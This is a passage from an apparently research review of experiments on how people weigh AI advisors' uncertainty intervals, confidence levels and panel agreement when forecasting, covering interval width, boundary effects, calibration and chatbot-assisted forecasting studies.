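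In the last study, people guessed how many of 100 survey respondents had given a particular answer, such as preferring politics to sports. An advisor's best guess of 56 might come with a 75% interval of 50 to 62 or a 95% interval of 46 to 66. Participants chose the advisor's answer 40.6% of the time with a 75% interval, 40.8% with a 95% interval, and 34.8% with no interval. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people mainly value signs that an advisor has thought about uncertainty, and care less about how much uncertainty there is.

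This study cannot show whether that is true. Both intervals came from the same margin-of-error calculation, and a bell curve with 75% of its probability between 50 and 62 has about 95% between 46 and 66. Someone who understood intervals perfectly would have treated the two alike. Both kinds of interval also contained the correct answer 60% of the time, because of how often the advisor's guesses were exactly right, off by 5 or off by 11.

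A proper test would keep the confidence level fixed and vary the width. The sports studies could not do this because each used one width for every game. The public data from the COVID-19 study might allow such a test, since participants saw one of 16 published forecasts, each with its own 95% interval.

If people do ignore width, adding an interval can make their estimates worse by persuading them to rely more on the AI. Suppose an interval of any width raises the weight they put on the AI from 0.48 to 0.52, the same increase as in the COVID-19 study. The person's typical error then falls from 5.7 to 5.5 in the top row of the table above, but rises from 10.9 to 11.5 in the bottom row, where 0.48 was already too much.

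Intervals also made people more likely to follow bad advice. In one baseball study, the advisor's predictions were random numbers, and participants' own predictions were more accurate. Participants still chose the advisor's prediction more often when it came with an interval (35.4% of the time, compared with 31.1% without one). In another study, participants followed good advice about 8 percentage points more often than random advice, so they could partly tell the two apart. But adding an interval had about the same effect on how often they followed each kind.

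A newer experiment with AI advice found the opposite effect. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 people predict health insurance costs with an AI system's help. People relied on the system less when they saw its uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction, although they were slightly more satisfied with the system.

Both results could occur if people pay attention to width. People shown only a number have to guess how uncertain it is. An interval gives them reason to follow the advice more if it is narrower than they would have guessed, and less if it is wider.

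### Comparing narrow and wide intervals

An early test with a machine-learning model varied the width directly. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked 95 people for single-number estimates of the monthly rents of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a simple model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw a curve of possible rents, either a bell curve with a standard deviation of $80 or $250, a lopsided curve, or a curve with two peaks.

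For someone whose own errors have a standard deviation of $250, the correct weight on the model would be 0.91 with the narrow bell curve and 0.5 with the wide one. People ended up closest to the model's prediction when they saw the narrow curve, but with every other curve they still ended up at least as close as people who saw no curve. This was true even of the curve with two peaks, where the predicted rent lay in the dip between them and was very unlikely.

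With about 19 people per group, these differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The experiment also gave participants little reason to care about width. McGrath and colleagues drew the curves by hand, so a wide curve did not mean the model was less accurate. They also paid bonuses for estimates close to the model's prediction, which they treated as the true rent.

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) studied choices between two options, such as whether a student would pass or fail a class. Participants made a choice and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, so this experiment did not record intervals either. Among 445 people, those shown the AI's uncertainty were slightly more accurate than those shown only its prediction, and their confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. In a second experiment,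 with 600 people, showing a range of probabilities instead of a single probability made no detectable difference.

This does not mean that people overlooked the width, because the width hardly matters for a choice between two options. A 70% chance of passing favours "pass" whether the range around it is 69% to 71% or 55% to 85%. The benefit of showing uncertainty may also be smaller in practice, since Marusich and colleagues used the correct answers to check the quality of the AI's uncertainty estimates beforehand, which is impossible for a forecast whose outcome is still unknown.

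The clearest evidence that people respond to width comes from two experiments on house prices in *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 80 people each priced 12 houses, saw a price range from a simulated AI system, and revised their price. The ranges varied from ±3% to ±90%, and their width reliably indicated the system's error. The middle of each range missed the true price by three-quarters of the stated percentage, or about 2% for the narrowest ranges and 68% for the widest.

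People moved less towards the middle of the AI's range when the range was wider. In the second experiment, with another 80 people, one group also saw how much of the uncertainty came from each of two sources, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". This group moved 88% of the way to the AI's estimate when both sources were very low. When both were very high, they moved 18% of the way, and in at least half of the responses they ignored the advice completely. The verbal labels may have contributed to this difference, so it may not be due to width alone.

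These participants may have responded more strongly than those who estimated rents because each saw both narrow and wide ranges. In the rent experiment, each person saw only one kind of curve, and it is hard to judge whether a standard deviation of $250 is large without a comparison. A forecaster who consults the same AI system on many questions can compare widths more easily. The widths in the house-price experiments also differed by a factor of 30, compared with about three for the rents, so smaller differences might still go unnoticed.

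### Chance in the world and gaps in the model's knowledge

The house-price experiments involved two sources of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that more training examples would not remove, such as how much a particular buyer likes a house. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which can occur when its training data includes few luxury homes, for example.

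The source of the uncertainty should affect how people revise their intervals. Suppose the person and the AI each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 because of what they don't know. The AI's interval is 83 to 157, much wider than these errors alone would make it, because it also includes further uncertainty with a standard deviation of 20.

If the further uncertainty comes from chance, it affects the person's forecast as much as the AI's. The person should still move halfway, to 110, but give a wide interval of 75 to 145. If it comes from a gap in the AI's knowledge that the person does not share, they should move only a sixth of the way and give an interval of 88 to 118. The same AI interval can therefore justify either a large move and a wide interval or a small move and a narrow one.

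People did not clearly distinguish between gaps in the AI's knowledge and randomness in the data. In the first house-price experiment, reliance fell somewhat faster as the interval widened when participants read that the uncertainty came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. This matches the calculation, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the second experiment found no significant difference at any level. Asrzad and colleagues found that, contrary to the calculation, randomness in the data reduced reliance more than gaps in knowledge did. None of these experiments recorded people's own intervals, where randomness in the data should have had its largest effect.

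Splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts did not change average reliance in the second house-price experiment, although people rejected the advice outright more often when either part was high. The distinction may also be hard to apply. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other.

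### Inside or outside the interval

People also seem to use an interval to check their own estimate. They tend to keep their estimate if it falls inside the interval and take the advice more seriously if it doesn't. Treating the interval's edges as the line between right and wrong is sometimes called the boundary effect.

In the first house-price experiment, the width of the AI's range strongly affected people whose first price lay outside it but had little effect on people whose price lay inside. According to the statistical model fitted by Holstein and colleagues, people outside a ±3% range moved nearly 90% of the way to its middle. For a ±90% range, they moved 57% of the way if the uncertainty was labelled as coming from the data and 42% if it was labelled as coming from the AI's lack of knowledge. People inside the range moved only about 30% of the way when it was ±3% and between 24%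 and 33% when it was ±90%.

Some of the gap between the two groups comes from distance to the advice rather than from the interval's edges. An estimate inside the interval is usually closer to the advice, and Schultze and colleagues found that people give little weight to very close advice even when it is a single number with no interval. Gaertig and Simmons provide a better comparison because they also sorted the people who never saw an interval by whether their first answer would have fallen inside it. The table shows how often people chose the advisor's answer or, for COVID-19, how far they moved towards it.

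| Prediction and interval | First answers inside | Inside: without → with interval | Outside: without → with interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football points, 75% (largest study) | 80% | 23.6% → 26.5% | 56.2% → 60.5% |
| COVID-19 deaths, 95% | 24% | 43% → 37% | 49% → 56% |
| Survey answers, 75% | 20% | 25.4% → 23.4% | 37.1% → 44.8% |
| Survey answers, 95% | 31% | 31.7% → 28.2% | 36.3% → 46.3% |

In the COVID-19 and survey studies, seeing the interval made people follow the advice more if their own estimate fell outside it and less if their estimate fell inside it. The decrease was statistically significant only in the COVID-19 study. In the football study, seeing the interval made both groups follow the advice more.

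The survey study also contains a hint that people notice the confidence level. Fewer people were outside the 95% interval than outside the 75% interval, but seeing it had a larger effect on them (10 percentage points against about 8). This makes sense, because falling outside a 95% interval is a stronger sign of error. These two differences offset each other, so the overall rates were nearly equal. The difference in effect is small, though, and the groups outside the two intervals were not quite the same people.

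*Advice Design to Increase the Use of Advice with an Interval* (Kagawa, Honda and Nosato, 2024) provides further evidence that people respond to an interval's edges. In the first experiment, 100 people in Japan each made 60 forecasts of monthly ridership on the New York subway. For each forecast, they gave a first answer, saw advice such as "130 ± 2", and gave a final answer. On average they moved 44% of the way to the centre of the advice. The distance from a person's first answer to the nearest edge was a better predictor of whether they used the advice, and how much weight they gave it, than the distance to the centre. People tended not to use the advice when their first answer was already inside the interval. The widths varied from zero to about ±56, but the analysis adjusts for width and does not estimate its effect.

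In a second experiment, the advice carried one of three labels. People moved 46% of the way towards advice from "specialists", 44% towards advice from "AI" and 35% towards advice from "laypeople". The AI and specialist labels had almost the same effect, unlike the statistical and expert labels in Önkal and colleagues' study. The label mainly affected whether people used the advice at all. They used it about 60% of the time when it came from laypeople and 69% of the time when it came from AI or specialists. When they did use it, they moved about equally far under all three labels.

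This fits a three-step model of how people use interval advice, which *The Impact of the Balance between Trust in Advice and Confidence* (Kagawa, Honda and Nosato, 2023) tested in four earlier experiments. In those experiments, too, the source of the advice affected people's decision whether to revise their first judgment. That decision depended on how much weight they gave their first judgment relative to the advice interval.

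Kagawa and colleagues then used the effect of distance to make advice more persuasive. When a person's first answer was inside the interval or close to it, their program could shift the whole interval further away. Someone who had answered 500 might see 540 ± 10 instead of the original forecast of 520 ± 10, so moving halfway would bring them to 520. For advice labelled as coming from laypeople, the shift raised the average weight from 0.41 to 0.57, measured against the original forecast.

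The method may improve a best guess, but it would harm anyone who has to give an interval. The range on the screen, 530 to 550, does not contain the forecast it is supposed to describe. A forecaster who moved their own bounds towards it would be using false information about both where the forecast lies and how uncertain it is.

The boundary effect leads to poor revisions even when the intervals are honest, because likelihood doesn't change abruptly at the edge of an interval. If an AI's forecast follows a bell curve, a value just inside its 90% interval is almost exactly as likely as one just outside, and both are about a quarter as likely as the central value. The position of the edge also depends on the confidence level. If the AI's estimate is 120 with a standard deviation of 10, a person's answer of 105 is inside the 90% interval, 104 to 136, but outside the 80% interval, 107 to 133.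 A designer could therefore change that person's reaction by displaying a different confidence level, without changing the forecast.

The less information an AI system has, the wider its interval should be, and the more likely that interval is to contain the forecaster's own estimate. A price range of ±90% includes most sensible guesses, so a forecaster who took it as confirmation would become more confident with little reason. None of these experiments tested whether forecasters do this.

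### What people picture inside the range

People might have less reason to move towards the centre if they thought every value inside an interval was equally likely. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, studied what people infer about those values. They told 200 students the average annual rainfall in four fictitious towns, along with an interval for each. For one town, students might be told there was a 95% chance of rainfall within 12 inches of the average. The other towns had 90%, 75% and 60% intervals, which were narrower so that all four implied the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches.

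The students then estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. They did not estimate the rainfall itself or receive advice. The correct answers were the same for every town, so a student who read the intervals correctly would have given the same three numbers each time.

| Distance from the average | Correct (bell curve) | If all values within the 95% interval were equally likely |
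|---|---|---|
| 3 inches | 38% | 24% |
| 6 inches | 68% | 48% |
| 9 inches | 86% | 71% |

Students gave worse answers after seeing the higher confidence levels. They more often answered as if rainfall followed a bell curve that was too spread out, or as if all values in the range were about equally likely. Students with better mathematical skills were more accurate overall but more prone to the second error. Rinne and Mazzocco had told everyone to answer quickly and intuitively, so people who took time to calculate might do better.

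Both errors make a forecast look less certain than it is. Someone who thinks all values in the 95% rainfall interval are equally likely would conclude that the middle half of the probability extends 6.3 inches either side of the average, when it actually extends 4. A forecaster who made the same mistake with an AI system's 95% interval would give the system too little weight and might leave their own interval too wide.

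Showing an interval at a lower confidence level, such as 75%, might help people understand the forecast, but more of their first answers would fall outside it. In the survey study, 69% of first answers fell outside the 95% interval and about 80% fell outside the 75% interval. People who treat the edges of the interval as the limits of what is plausible may abandon reasonable estimates that the AI's forecast does not rule out.

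## Whether people's certainty follows the AI's certainty

The experiments on interval width mostly recorded how far people moved their estimates, not how sure they felt afterwards. Other experiments measured certainty, but as a confidence rating or a probability for a yes-or-no answer. If AI advice makes people surer by these measures, it probably also leads forecasters to give narrower ranges, but the ratings can't show where those ranges would lie or how wide they would be.

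For example, the person whose 90% interval is 84 to 116 should be 69% confident that the true value is above 95. Suppose this confidence rises to 80% after AI advice. The person may have moved the whole interval up to 87 to 120 without changing its width, or kept the same centre and narrowed the interval to 90 to 110. Both changes give the same confidence figure, but only the second makes the interval more precise.

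### Confidence drifting towards the AI's

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI system and 40 alone again. For each question, they used a slider to give an answer and a confidence between 51% and 100%. The AI system was right on 80% of its questions and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was well calibrated overall. Participants were right 64% of the time without its help.

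In the second stage, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to 80.4%, even though they gave each rating before seeing the system's prediction for that question. In the third stage, without the system, their average confidence was still 0.3 standard deviations closer than at the start. The shift was similar whether the system advised people, acted as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched. Confidence shifted less among the half of participants who saw the correct answer after every question, and by the third stage it was no longer clearly different from where it began.

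No group answered all 120 questions without the AI system, so practice may explain some of the shift toward the system's certainty. Most participants started out less sure than the system, and people may grow surer as a task becomes familiar. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who had been surer than the system became less sure, which practice would not explain. But people with unusually high confidence in one stage tend to have lower confidence in the next, even without seeing an AI's estimates.

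The shift harmed most participants because they were already overconfident. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were surer than their accuracy justified but less sure than the AI system. Someone who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident is overconfident by 8 percentage points, and moving to 78% raises this to 14. The shift could help the 25 people who were overconfident and surer than the system, and it could help the 44 underconfident people up to a point.

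Participants who received the system's advice also rated their confidence in a final answer after seeing its prediction. These ratings averaged within 3 points of the system's confidence, compared with about 8 points for their first answers. The final answers matched the system's prediction 88% of the time, so they were probably right about three-quarters of the time. A confidence of 80% was therefore only slightly too high for these answers, but much too high for those participants could give alone.

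When the AI system acted as a partner, the program chose the answer of whichever was more confident, the person or the system. If people's confidence drifts towards the system's, any rule that compares the two confidence levels becomes worse at identifying when the person is more likely to be right. Consistent with this, worse-calibrated participants had lower joint accuracy (a correlation of −0.43).

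People may become less sure on the particular questions where the AI is unsure, which an average over 40 questions does not show. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's confidence was slightly lower when the AI's certainty was low, averaging about 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.9 when it was high. This difference may not be a response to the AI, since people could have found the same questions difficult on their own.

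People can also change their answer without changing their certainty. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis with an AI system, some people became moderately less confident when the system contradicted them. Others adopted the system's view and were about as confident in it as they had been in their own. A forecaster who reacted like the second group would move an interval without changing its width.

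### A cautious display that improved calibration

If people pick up an AI system's general level of certainty, a cautious system might make overconfident people better calibrated. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues tested this with 300 novices, who judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed "blasts". Too many of these immature cells can be a sign of cancer. Participants knew that half the images showed blasts.

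After studying 40 examples, participants went through three phases. They first judged 100 images and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI system's prediction after each one instead. Finally, they judged 180 images without feedback or AI predictions. More accurate probabilities in this phase improved their chance of winning a $4 bonus. The analysis compares the first phase with 120 of the judgments in the last.

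All participants saw output from the same AI system, a neural network that classified about 94% of the images correctly. Its developers had trained it to predict people's average judgments, so its probabilities were roughly as uncertain as people's, which was far too uncertain for such an accurate system. One group of 100 saw these conservative probabilities. Another saw probabilities recalibrated to match the system's accuracy, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for over 80% of the images. The third saw only a verdict, "blast" or "non-blast".

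To measure calibration, Hegeman and colleagues sorted each person's judgments into five equal ranges of probability, such as 80% to 100%. They then calculated:

calibration error = average of (mean stated probability − actual share of blasts)²

The average gives more weight to ranges with more judgments. If someone's judgments in the top range average 95% but only 70% of those cells are blasts, the gap is 0.25 and its square is about 0.063. A perfect score is zero, although with 100 judgments even a perfectly calibrated person would score about 0.008 because of chance.

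| What participants saw | Their error before the AI | Their error after the AI | Error of the AI's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.005 |
| Verdicts only | 0.067 | 0.067 | – |

Only the group with the conservative display improved, and its improvement was clearly larger than the change in either other group. The typical gap between stated probability and reality, calculated by taking square roots, fell from about 25 percentage points to 20. According to a curve fitted to the judgments, when an average participant in this group said 95%, about 73% of the cells were blasts before the AI phase and 83% after it. The verdict-only group had also seen 100 correct answers and 100 highly accurate verdicts, but its calibration did not change.

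Participants with the conservative display did not become better than the others at recognising blasts. Their resolution, which measures how well their probabilities separated blasts from other cells, rose from 0.058 to 0.068 out of a maximum of 0.25, not clearly more than in the other groups. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups.

Participants also did not seem to learn which cells deserved more doubt. Hegeman and colleagues checked this by correcting for each person's overall tendency to exaggerate, which cancels out any general increase in caution. If participants had learned to tell hard cells from easy ones, their corrected probabilities should have become more spread out, especially in the two groups that saw probabilities from the AI. The spread increased only slightly, and about equally in all three groups. This check was exploratory, but it agrees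 with the results for resolution and accuracy.

The conservative display probably worked best because its level of uncertainty suited the novices. They classified only about 70% of the cells correctly, yet almost half the probabilities they gave were at most 10% or at least 90%. The recalibrated display gave them an example of near-certainty that was justified for a system with 94% accuracy but not for them.

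For intervals, the equivalent lesson would be to widen every range by about the same factor. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the true value 59% of the time could raise that to 75% by making each interval 40% wider, but would still not know which intervals needed the most extra width.

These results only partly support the idea that people's certainty follows the AI's. The conservative display made people less certain, but the recalibrated display did not make them noticeably more certain, even though it was much more extreme than their own judgments. Perhaps participants knew that their own judgments didn't justify as much certainty as the system's. They had read that the system was about 94% accurate, and they had seen in the first phase how often they were wrong.

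The experiment also cannot show that miscalibration itself was useful. Unlike the recalibrated display, the conservative one understated the system's accuracy, but it also showed lower confidence, which is the more likely reason for the improvement. A less accurate system with calibrated probabilities would also show lower confidence, and novices might learn just as much from it.

More importantly for forecasters, the test took place after the AI was withdrawn, so the best display for training could be a poor one for daily use. People who can still see an accurate system may do better with its calibrated probabilities. Someone who copied the recalibrated display would have a calibration error of 0.005, compared with 0.036 for someone who copied the conservative one. Hegeman and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kailas Vodrahalli and others in which making an AI's advice more extreme improved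 people's decisions.

The study covered one visual task in a single session, so the improvement may not last or extend to other tasks. Binary outcomes also make caution easier to learn, because people can move towards 50%. Someone estimating a price or a quantity has no such fixed point and has to work out how much to widen the range.

### Advice that expresses no doubt

Many AI answers come without a probability. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"*, studied how such answers affect people who can decline to answer a question. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the AI model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

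In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated, the rates were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as strong in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically. Without payment for accuracy, people declined 35% of the questions when they had no AI and 1% when they saw its answers.

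Participants in the second experiment also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI, no payment | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 38 |
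| AI, payment | 2% | 17% | 74 |

If the ratings are read as percentages, people without AI or payment were almost perfectly calibrated on average, while those with AI were overconfident by 66 percentage points. People who declined to answer cannot fully account for the low ratings without AI. Even if they had all rated their confidence at zero, the average for the remaining answers would have been only about 36.

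Participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail, so their reliance on it may have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have been, because the AI was usually wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly. Someone who expects an AI system to be right three times out of four should be about 75% confident in its answer, and would be well calibrated if that expectation held across ordinary questions. The experiments show that people failed to notice when the AI was unreliable, but they do not show that people trust AI too much in general.

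When the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI were 74% confident on average, so answering made sense given what they believed. People without AI averaged only 38% but still answered 79% of the questions, so they may have said "I don't know" too rarely. Even so, they lost only a little over 1 cent per question, compared with about 6 cents for people with AI. The AI led to larger losses by changing what people believed. Payment only partly corrected this, by making people consult the AI slightly less often and answer more questions correctly.

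A very wide range is the closest thing to "I don't know" in interval forecasting. AI advice might discourage forecasters from giving one, although an interval also lets them express doubt without refusing to answer. Confidence ratings may have let people do the same here. Without AI or payment, people declined 17% of the questions in the experiment that asked for ratings, and between 32% and 44% in the four that did not. The jump in confidence is therefore a better guide to how intervals might change than the drop in refusals.

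Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) found much smaller effects on confidence in a study of longer tasks, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. They asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and to rate their confidence in their own planning from 1 to 7 before and after writing each plan. In the first experiment, 200 people could request a plan written by GPT-4, and they did so for 81% of the events. Confidence rose most when people declined the advice, but the people who declined may have been different to begin with.

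In the second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice on two of their four events or on none. Among people who began with average confidence, final confidence was the same with and without advice. People who began one standard deviation below average ended about 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than without it, and those who began one standard deviation above average ended about 0.11 lower. This pattern was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the advice raised people's confidence in themselves.

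In the first experiment, people who requested advice wrote slightly less complete plans when they were more confident, which suggested that AI had disrupted their calibration. In the experiment that assigned advice at random, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and advice made no clear difference to this relationship. The first result may therefore reflect who chose to ask for help.

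Advice also did not affect how confident people felt before the last event, which everyone planned alone. The shift did last in Li and colleagues' experiment, where people had seen 40 numerical confidence levels for the same kind of question. People in this study saw only two plans, for different events and with no stated confidence. A lasting change may require more repetition or an explicit level of certainty to imitate.

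Explanations can also raise confidence without improving answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw an AI prediction, and then an explanation of it. The prediction made them more accurate, but the explanation raised only their confidence.

### Panels of AI advisors

A forecaster can also ask several AI systems the same question and treat their agreement as a measure of certainty. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to such panels. In the main experiment, 260 people in Japan made 50 predictions about one of three subjects: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They answered, saw advice and written explanations from one, three or five AI advisors, and answered again.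 Each advisor was a simple statistical model that was 70% accurate.

Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 6 before and after the advice. The table shows how their confidence changed with the panel's vote. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Panel's vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | +0.51* | +0.40* | +0.40* |
| 2–1 | −0.21* | −0.23* | −0.22* |
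| 5–0 | +0.43* | +0.34* | +0.49* |
| 4–1 | +0.22 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| 3–2 | −0.62* | −0.41* | −0.14 |

Unanimous panels made people more confident on all three subjects. One dissenter in a panel of three made them less confident, while one in a panel of five left their confidence about the same. A 3–2 split clearly lowered confidence on two of the three subjects.

Greater confidence after a unanimous vote was partly justified, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. But people often followed unanimous panels that were wrong. When their own first answer was correct and all three advisors disagreed with it, they kept it only 21% of the time for income, 42% for reoffending and 32% for dating. When only two of the three advisors disagreed, people kept their correct answer between 60% and 75% of the time.

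How much confidence a majority vote deserves depends on whether the advisors make the same mistakes. Suppose each advisor is right 70% of the time and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The next table shows the chance that the majority is right in two cases. In the first, the advisors' errors are independent on every question. In the second, their errors are independent on half the questions. On the other half, all the advisors rely on the same clue and give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time.

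| Panel's vote | Independent errors | Same clue on half the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 93% | 76% |
| 2–1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 74% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 70% |

If the advisors' errors are independent, only the majority's lead matters, so a 4–1 vote is as strong evidence as a 3–0 vote. Participants became much surer after 3–0 than after 4–1, so they seem to have reacted to the dissenter as well as to the lead. If the advisors share errors, a 4–1 vote is better evidence than a 5–0 vote, because a dissenter shows that the advisors are not all relying on the same clue, as unanimous panels often are. Real panels will rarely fit either case exactly, but a forecaster who knows only the vote cannot tell how strong the evidence from a unanimous answer is.

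In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw the separate outputs that an AI system had combined into its advice. They were more likely to follow the advice when those outputs agreed, even though it was right 75% of the time whether or not they did.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option considerably more often than the third of the time expected by chance, and more accurate models had more similar errors. In a much smaller test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 15 difficult science questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance.

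Shared errors can be rare, however. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models gave a unanimous but apparently wrong answer on only six of 198 science problems. Two of those six were not genuine shared errors, and the other four came from conventions or shortcuts the models shared, such as reporting an energy change per mole. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied language models used as judges, adds that the pattern of shared errors matters as well as their overall correlation. A panel could therefore be reliable on most questions and still be unanimously wrong on a particular kind of question.

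No experiment in this group asked people for an interval after they saw a panel, but the likely effect of ignoring shared errors can be calculated. Suppose five AI systems forecast the same quantity, each system's error has a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between any two systems' errors is 0.5. A 90% interval around their average should be about 25 wide. A forecaster who treats the errors as independent would make it about 15 wide, and it would contain the true value only 66% of the time.

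## Forecasting studies with AI assistants

Professional forecasters use AI on questions that nobody can answer yet, often through a chat window that gives them more than a single number. Several studies come closer to these conditions than the laboratory tasks do, because they use real events or company sales. None of them recorded a person's range both before and after AI advice. Most recorded a single number or probability, and only after the person had access to the AI, so they can compare people who had different kinds of help but cannot show how anyone revised a first opinion.

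### A good assistant and an overconfident one

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people with access to a chatbot answered six questions about the end of December 2023, more than five weeks in advance. They predicted quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea that month. Participants gave a single number for each quantity, without an interval, and did not make an unaided forecast first.

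One group used an assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster (someone with an exceptionally good forecasting record) and to give a best estimate with an uncertainty interval. Another group used an assistant instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). Both assistants ran on GPT-4-Turbo without internet access. The control group used a weaker model instructed not to forecast.

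In the table, errors are in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question, and lower is better.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Prompted to forecast well | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Prompted to be overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

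The well-prompted assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

The ranking depends on one question, which asked for Bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of the computing power behind the network. Many participants seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead, which is a far smaller number. People with the overconfident assistant made this mistake less than half as often. Without that question, the well-prompted assistant reduced the error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, though the confusion is a good reason to exclude it.

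Even then, people with the overconfident assistant made more accurate best estimates than the control group, but this doesn't show how sure they were. Suppose people's 90% intervals have a hit rate of 50%, which is typical without advice, and an assistant cuts their errors by 28%. The hit rate rises to 65% if they keep their intervals the same width, but falls to 36% if the assistant's certainty leads them to halve the width. The experiment would have recorded the same gain in accuracy either way.

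Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant's group had a median forecast nearly twice as far off as the control group's, even though its members were more accurate on average. The assistant may have prevented wild guesses, which weigh heavily in an average, while pushing many people in the same wrong direction. A manager who polled several of these forecasters might see their answers agree and wrongly conclude that a narrow range was safe. With all six questions, however, the overconfident assistant's group had the best medians, so this result is also fragile.

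The 24% and 28% gains are relative to a control group that used a weak chatbot, and the experiment had no group working without an assistant.

The models in these studies are now old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and professionals still beat the bots in a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. Even if AI systems have not reached parity, a current one deserves more weight than GPT-4-Turbo did, so narrowing an interval after its advice is more often justified.

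### Checking a guess against a chatbot

People also differ in how they use an assistant. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study with 78 people in 26 teams of three. Each team worked on 10 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events, and each member entered their own probability. Fourteen teams could use a language model, and their members did not record an unaided forecast first.

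Ming scored the forecasts by their mean squared error, multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 25.

| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| "Automators", who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| "Validators", who used the model to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |
| Language models alone (average of four) | – | 5.5 |
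| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |

The cyborgs did better than any of the four models and almost as well as the market. But Ming sorted people into these styles afterwards, based on how they had worked, so the comparison does not show that adopting a style would make anyone more accurate. The cyborgs also scored much higher than other AI users on curiosity and intellectual humility, and such people might have done well with any method. Teammates worked together on the same questions, so the nine cyborgs provide less evidence than nine people working separately would.

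The validators are the most like the oil analyst, since they started with a guess and then consulted an AI. Their score suggests that they were badly overconfident. If a forecaster is calibrated, the expected score for an event given probability p is:

expected score = 100 × p × (1 − p)

This is never more than 25. Someone who was 90% sure of every answer and wrong 38% of the time would score 31.7. With only nine validators, the margin of error is wide (20.6 to 42.7), so the true average could be 25 or less.

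According to Ming, validators used the model to support their own reasoning and rarely to challenge it. That would fit Soll and colleagues' finding that agreement from a good advisor makes people more confident. But Ming did not record the validators' first guesses, so the validators may have been just as overconfident before they consulted the model.

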